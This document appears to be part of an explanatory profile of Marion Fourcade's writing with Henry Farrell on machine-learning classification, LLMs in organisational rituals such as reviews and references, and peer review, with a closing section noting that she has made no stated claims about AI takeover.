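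## What does she say about machine learning and generative AI?

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023), Fourcade and Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, compare machine learning with bureaucracy and ask how each affects people's ability to answer back. Borrowers in the same risk band, for example, can hardly organise if none of them knows that the band exists. The article appeared in the Winter 2023 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, around the time ChatGPT came out, though Farrell's website dates it to February 2024. It deals mostly with programs that classify people and has only a couple of sentences on generative AI.

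### Classification by clerks and by machine learning

The title adapts "high modernism", the political scientist James Scott's term for the way modern states simplified societies to govern them. Officials imposed surnames to tax individuals, and they redesigned the streets of Paris to make the city easier to control. Businesses did much the same, as when grain buyers created grades that gave them an advantage over the farmers who sold to them.

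Farrell and Fourcade call social ordering by machine learning "high-tech modernism". It has partly replaced the older methods and partly been added to them. A bureaucracy uses broad categories that most people understand, such as "married" or "Irish", while machine learning can produce much narrower ones. In unsupervised learning, the program groups similar cases without people labelling any examples first, so the groups may have no name and make no sense to anyone. Netflix has sorted its viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities". Each film someone watches can move them to a different one, and a viewer with unusual enough tastes might cause a new one to form.

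Farrell and Fourcade take from the philosopher Ian Hacking the idea that people react to the categories they are put in. They may grow into a label, reject it or argue about where its boundary lies, and officials may then change the category. But people can only do this deliberately if they know about the label. A machine-learning system can assign them to a group, record how they respond and reassign them without their finding out. They still affect the categories unintentionally, because every click is a response. Anyone who wants to object will probably need a computing specialist, who may not understand the system either.

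The change is clearest in credit. Before the 1970s, American lenders often refused to serve poor and mainly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, and Farrell and Fourcade say that anyone who looked at a map could see it. Individual credit scores left less visible evidence of discrimination. Machine learning has since let lenders use much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Suppose a lender charges more to people whose phone batteries are usually almost empty. These people have no neighbourhood in common and no reason to think of themselves as a group. If most of them are Black, they would need the lender's data to prove it.

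The argument is convincing for categories as obscure as this one, but less so for credit scores. Americans can look up their scores through services like Credit Karma, even if they can't see exactly how a lender uses them. Visible categories didn't always help, either. Farrell and Fourcade acknowledge that democratic governments often ignored complaints about the old categories, especially from marginalised groups, and that authoritarian governments were liable to respond with force to anything beyond passive resistance. People need to see a category to contest it, but they also need a court, a union or an election in which to do so. The law can partly meet these needs. Farrell and Fourcade mention a European Commission proposal to require frequent human review of "high risk" algorithms in areas such as credit and employment, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

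Machine learning also hides who is in charge. Every such system has an objective function, the quantity its owner wants it to maximise. A social media company usually chooses engagement, which keeps people scrolling past advertisements, while Amazon cares more about sales. Users see only a list of posts or products, which companies can present as the wisdom of the crowd. Farrell and Fourcade think this is a more corrosive danger than the manipulation that worries Zuboff, which may or may not work. In their view, people have come to believe that a system in which "anything goes" is essential to their freedom, so they will defend it. But Farrell and Fourcade aren't nostalgic for rule by experts, and say of the struggle between coders and an older professional elite that "neither is disinterested".

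In *High-Tech Modernism*, a reply in the same issue, the economist William Janeway (2023) calls the idea powerful but says that it seems designed for advanced, more or less liberal economies. Reviewers later said much the same of the book. Janeway also wanted Farrell and Fourcade to consider the limits of machine learning and how it changes the content and management of work. Their next joint piece was about office work, but it dealt with a different technology.

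### Language models and office ritual

Fourcade and Farrell (2024) published *Large Language Models Will Upend Human Rituals* in *The Economist* on 4 September 2024. The essay begins with a short story by Arthur C. Clarke in which monks buy a computer to write out the nine billion names of God more quickly, and the stars then start going out.

Fourcade and Farrell are interested in more ordinary rituals. An organisational ritual is a routine performance, such as a reference letter or an annual review, that affirms shared rules and expectations. A gift on Employee Appreciation Day may be worth almost nothing, but it reminds everyone that the organisation has customs they are expected to keep. Such occasions call for familiar words, adjusted a little for the person and the date. LLMs are very good at producing these, and people were already using them for mandatory statements, end-of-year reports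 and routine emails.

Farrell explained where some of the ideas came from in a newsletter post, *There's a killer app for Large Language Models*, which also reprints parts of the essay. A friend of his worked for an organisation that required a statement on diversity, equity and inclusion. The friend spent hours writing a thoughtful one, then had ChatGPT generate another for comparison. The friend submitted the first but suspected the organisation would have preferred ChatGPT's bland version.

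Farrell also made an observation about Schelling points, which are obvious choices that let people coordinate without communicating. The game theorist Thomas Schelling asked his students how they would meet someone in New York on a given day if they hadn't agreed on a time or place and couldn't contact each other. They tended to choose Grand Central Station at midday. Two people picking at random from 100 places and 24 hours would meet, on average, only once in 2,400 attempts. Grand Central at midday works because each person expects the other to think of it, and expects the other to expect the same of them.

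Farrell noticed, while playing with ChatGPT, that it was very good at finding such points, even for problems unlikely to be in its training data. He connects this with an argument by another game theorist, Michael Chwe, that public rituals create common knowledge. People at a ceremony hear the message and see that everyone else has heard it. Similarly, a reference letter in the usual form is easy to write and read because both sides know what the usual phrases mean. An LLM that converges on those phrases makes this coordination easier. Farrell's evidence is informal, but the idea is plausible, since developers train LLMs on a huge record of what people usually say.

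Fourcade put her name to the whole essay, but it is harder to tell which ideas were hers. Farrell describes organisational sociology as her area of expertise, so the account of how rituals hold organisations together may well owe most to her, but he doesn't say so.

### Why it matters who wrote the review

Many rituals also involve finding something out. A manager who writes an annual review has to think about what the employee did that year, and a referee has to read the paper. Fourcade and Farrell mainly worry that LLMs let people perform the ritual without doing this work. The organisation still gets a document in the right form, but perhaps nobody has thought about the person it describes.

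The employee may also stop believing in the review. Fourcade and Farrell say that people take a bad evaluation differently if they think the manager "sweated over it" than if they suspect that he "farmed it out to an algorithm". This is because a detailed review used to be evidence of effort. Suppose that 70% of managers are careful, and that careful managers write a detailed review 90% of the time, while careless ones do so only 10% of the time. An employee who receives a detailed review can then be about 95% sure that the manager was careful (0.63 divided by 0.66). If everyone has an LLM and careless managers also produce detailed reviews 90% of the time, the figure falls to 70%, the same as before the employee received the review. Careful managers lose too, because their reviews no longer show their effort.

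In his newsletter, Farrell credits Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo with a similar argument that uses game theory and results from computer science. The argument holds even if the LLM writes well. In the example, every sentence in the second set of reviews could be better than those in the first, and employees could still learn nothing about their managers from it.

This seems to conflict with Fourcade's account of credit scores, which people welcomed because they took the decision away from a prejudiced loan officer. If people trust a score because no human judgment went into it, they might trust an automated review for the same reason. The most likely explanation is that people expect a score to apply the same rule to everyone, but expect a review to show that someone has paid attention to one person. An LLM-written review that a manager signs without reading meets neither expectation.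 But an employee with a spiteful manager might reasonably prefer a program that applied the same standard to the whole department, and Fourcade and Farrell don't discuss that case in the parts of the essay that Farrell reprints.

They may also overestimate how much care went into these documents before. Managers have long copied last year's review, and most people who read many reference letters learn to discount the praise. The ritual survived because people could usually still tell a careful letter from a careless one, and LLMs threaten that ability.

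### The dispute over peer review

Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, is more hopeful. Farrell quotes him citing experiments in which 82.4% of scientists found AI peer reviews more useful than at least some of the human reviews they had received. Mollick adds that AI is reasonably good at spotting errors, though not yet as good as people.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the AI review only has to beat the least useful human one. Suppose a paper receives three human reviews and one from an AI that is as good as a typical reviewer. The AI review will come last a quarter of the time, so it will beat at least one human review 75% of the time. With four human reviews, the figure is 80%. The 82.4% result is therefore roughly what one would expect from an AI of about average quality. That still supports Mollick, since an average review within minutes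 would be worth having, and the models that produced this result are now more than two years old. But he also worries that scientific publishing was not designed for AI-written papers that other AIs review and summarise.

Speaking for both authors, Farrell says they are "more pessimistic". He expects LLMs to do terribly at identifying innovative work. He also argues that peer review depends on the belief that the reviewer took real care, so using LLMs could break the bargain between authors and reviewers. The essay predicts that references, peer reviews and even scientific papers will become less trustworthy.

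The first objection concerns ability, so better models could overcome it. The second concerns legitimacy, and the 82.4% figure has little bearing on it, because a scientist can find a review useful and still resent a journal for not asking a human to read the paper. Farrell wrote that there was "a lot of evidence", some circumstantial and some scientific, that people were handing such tasks to LLMs, but even an exact count of AI-written reviews would only show how common the practice is. Researchers could test the claim about legitimacy by giving employees or authors identical reviews, telling half the participants that a person wrote the text and the other half that an LLM did, and comparing how fair each group thinks the verdict is. They could repeat the experiment with excellent reviews and poor ones to see whether quality makes up for the lack of human effort.

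### What survives if the output is excellent?

The essay argues that LLMs suit ritual because they "have no internal mental processes", and it quotes the writer Dan Davies as saying that they tend to produce "maximally unsurprising outcomes". Both descriptions date from September 2024. Eight days after the essay appeared, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

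By 2026 the output surprised even experts. In March, a programmer's blog quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth's reaction to learning that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (Willison 2026). Knuth began with "Shock! Shock!" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

A larger result followed in October. The 3-SAT problem asks whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps, which for 100 variables is more than a million trillion trillion. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some fixed number δ above zero for which no algorithm can do better than about 2^(δn). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose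 exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

This doesn't settle whether Claude has mental processes, which depends on what the phrase means. But Fourcade and Farrell argued that LLMs suit conventional writing because they lack mental processes, and that explanation no longer works. A model that can overturn a well-known hypothesis can also write a dull reference letter. The letter is dull because reference letters are expected to be, and a person would probably write something similar. Their practical point, that LLMs are well suited to organisational ritual, is still right.

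Farrell's prediction about innovative work is more doubtful. The 3-SAT result removes the easiest reason for assuming that LLMs can't be good referees, which was that they only repeat what is common. It doesn't prove that they can be, because finding a new algorithm is different from recognising one in someone else's manuscript.

The 3-SAT paper is also a good test of the claim that scientific papers will become less trustworthy. Hexagon, the site that hosts it, labels the text as primarily AI-generated and rates human understanding of it as "some parts". Fourcade and Farrell's account implies that readers should be suspicious of such a paper. But there is a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In mathematics, this kind of checking can replace trust in the author. Nobody can check a performance review this way, because there is no formal definition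 of a good colleague.

The argument about care is therefore strongest where people cannot verify the result themselves. Suppose an LLM reads a year of an employee's work and writes a perfectly accurate review, which the manager signs. The employee asks what to do differently next year, and the manager doesn't know. The review contains knowledge that the manager, who decides on promotions, lacks. A company could deal with this by making managers read and defend what they sign, or by letting the LLM make the decisions. The second option would make the review much more like the scores in *The Ordinal Society*.

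### Superintelligence and AI takeover

A limited web search found no statement by Fourcade on AI takeover or superintelligence, though she may have discussed either in an unrecorded lecture. In October 2023 she moderated a panel on AI in academia, which Berkeley News released as a podcast titled *The transformative potential of AI in academia*. The opinions in its published description are those of the panellists, an astronomer, a psychologist and a scholar of Spanish literature. Her invitation to the 2026 sociology panel on AI doesn't show her position either.

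Farrell has written about the subject repeatedly with people other than Fourcade, and those papers may not reflect her views. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Science*, argues that large models are not intelligent agents. It compares them to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. In this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. The article says talk of superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from the real problems, such as who gains and loses income and whether culture becomes more uniform. *AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) goes further, saying that the Singularity, the moment when technology is supposed to transform everything, began two centuries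 ago with the Industrial Revolution.

Fourcade is not an author of either piece. Much in the *Science* article resembles her work with Farrell, including the comparison with bureaucracy and the use of Scott, so she may well agree with some of it. But the article also makes technical claims that she has not put her name to, such as that making models larger won't turn them into agents. Some of these are now out of date. In 2025 the article said that even the newest reasoning models regularly started from dialogue with a human user, but the Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm worked through 14 million tokens without human input.

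Her closest comment in print on AI takeover is the line about internal mental processes in *The Economist*. It has little bearing on the question, because people who fear a takeover mostly worry about what AI systems will do, not whether they have experiences. A chess program can beat its owner without any mental life. In her work on scores and on high-tech modernism, the people who own the systems and choose what to maximise hold dangerous amounts of power. Someone could easily worry about that and also about losing control of the systems themselves, but they are different concerns.
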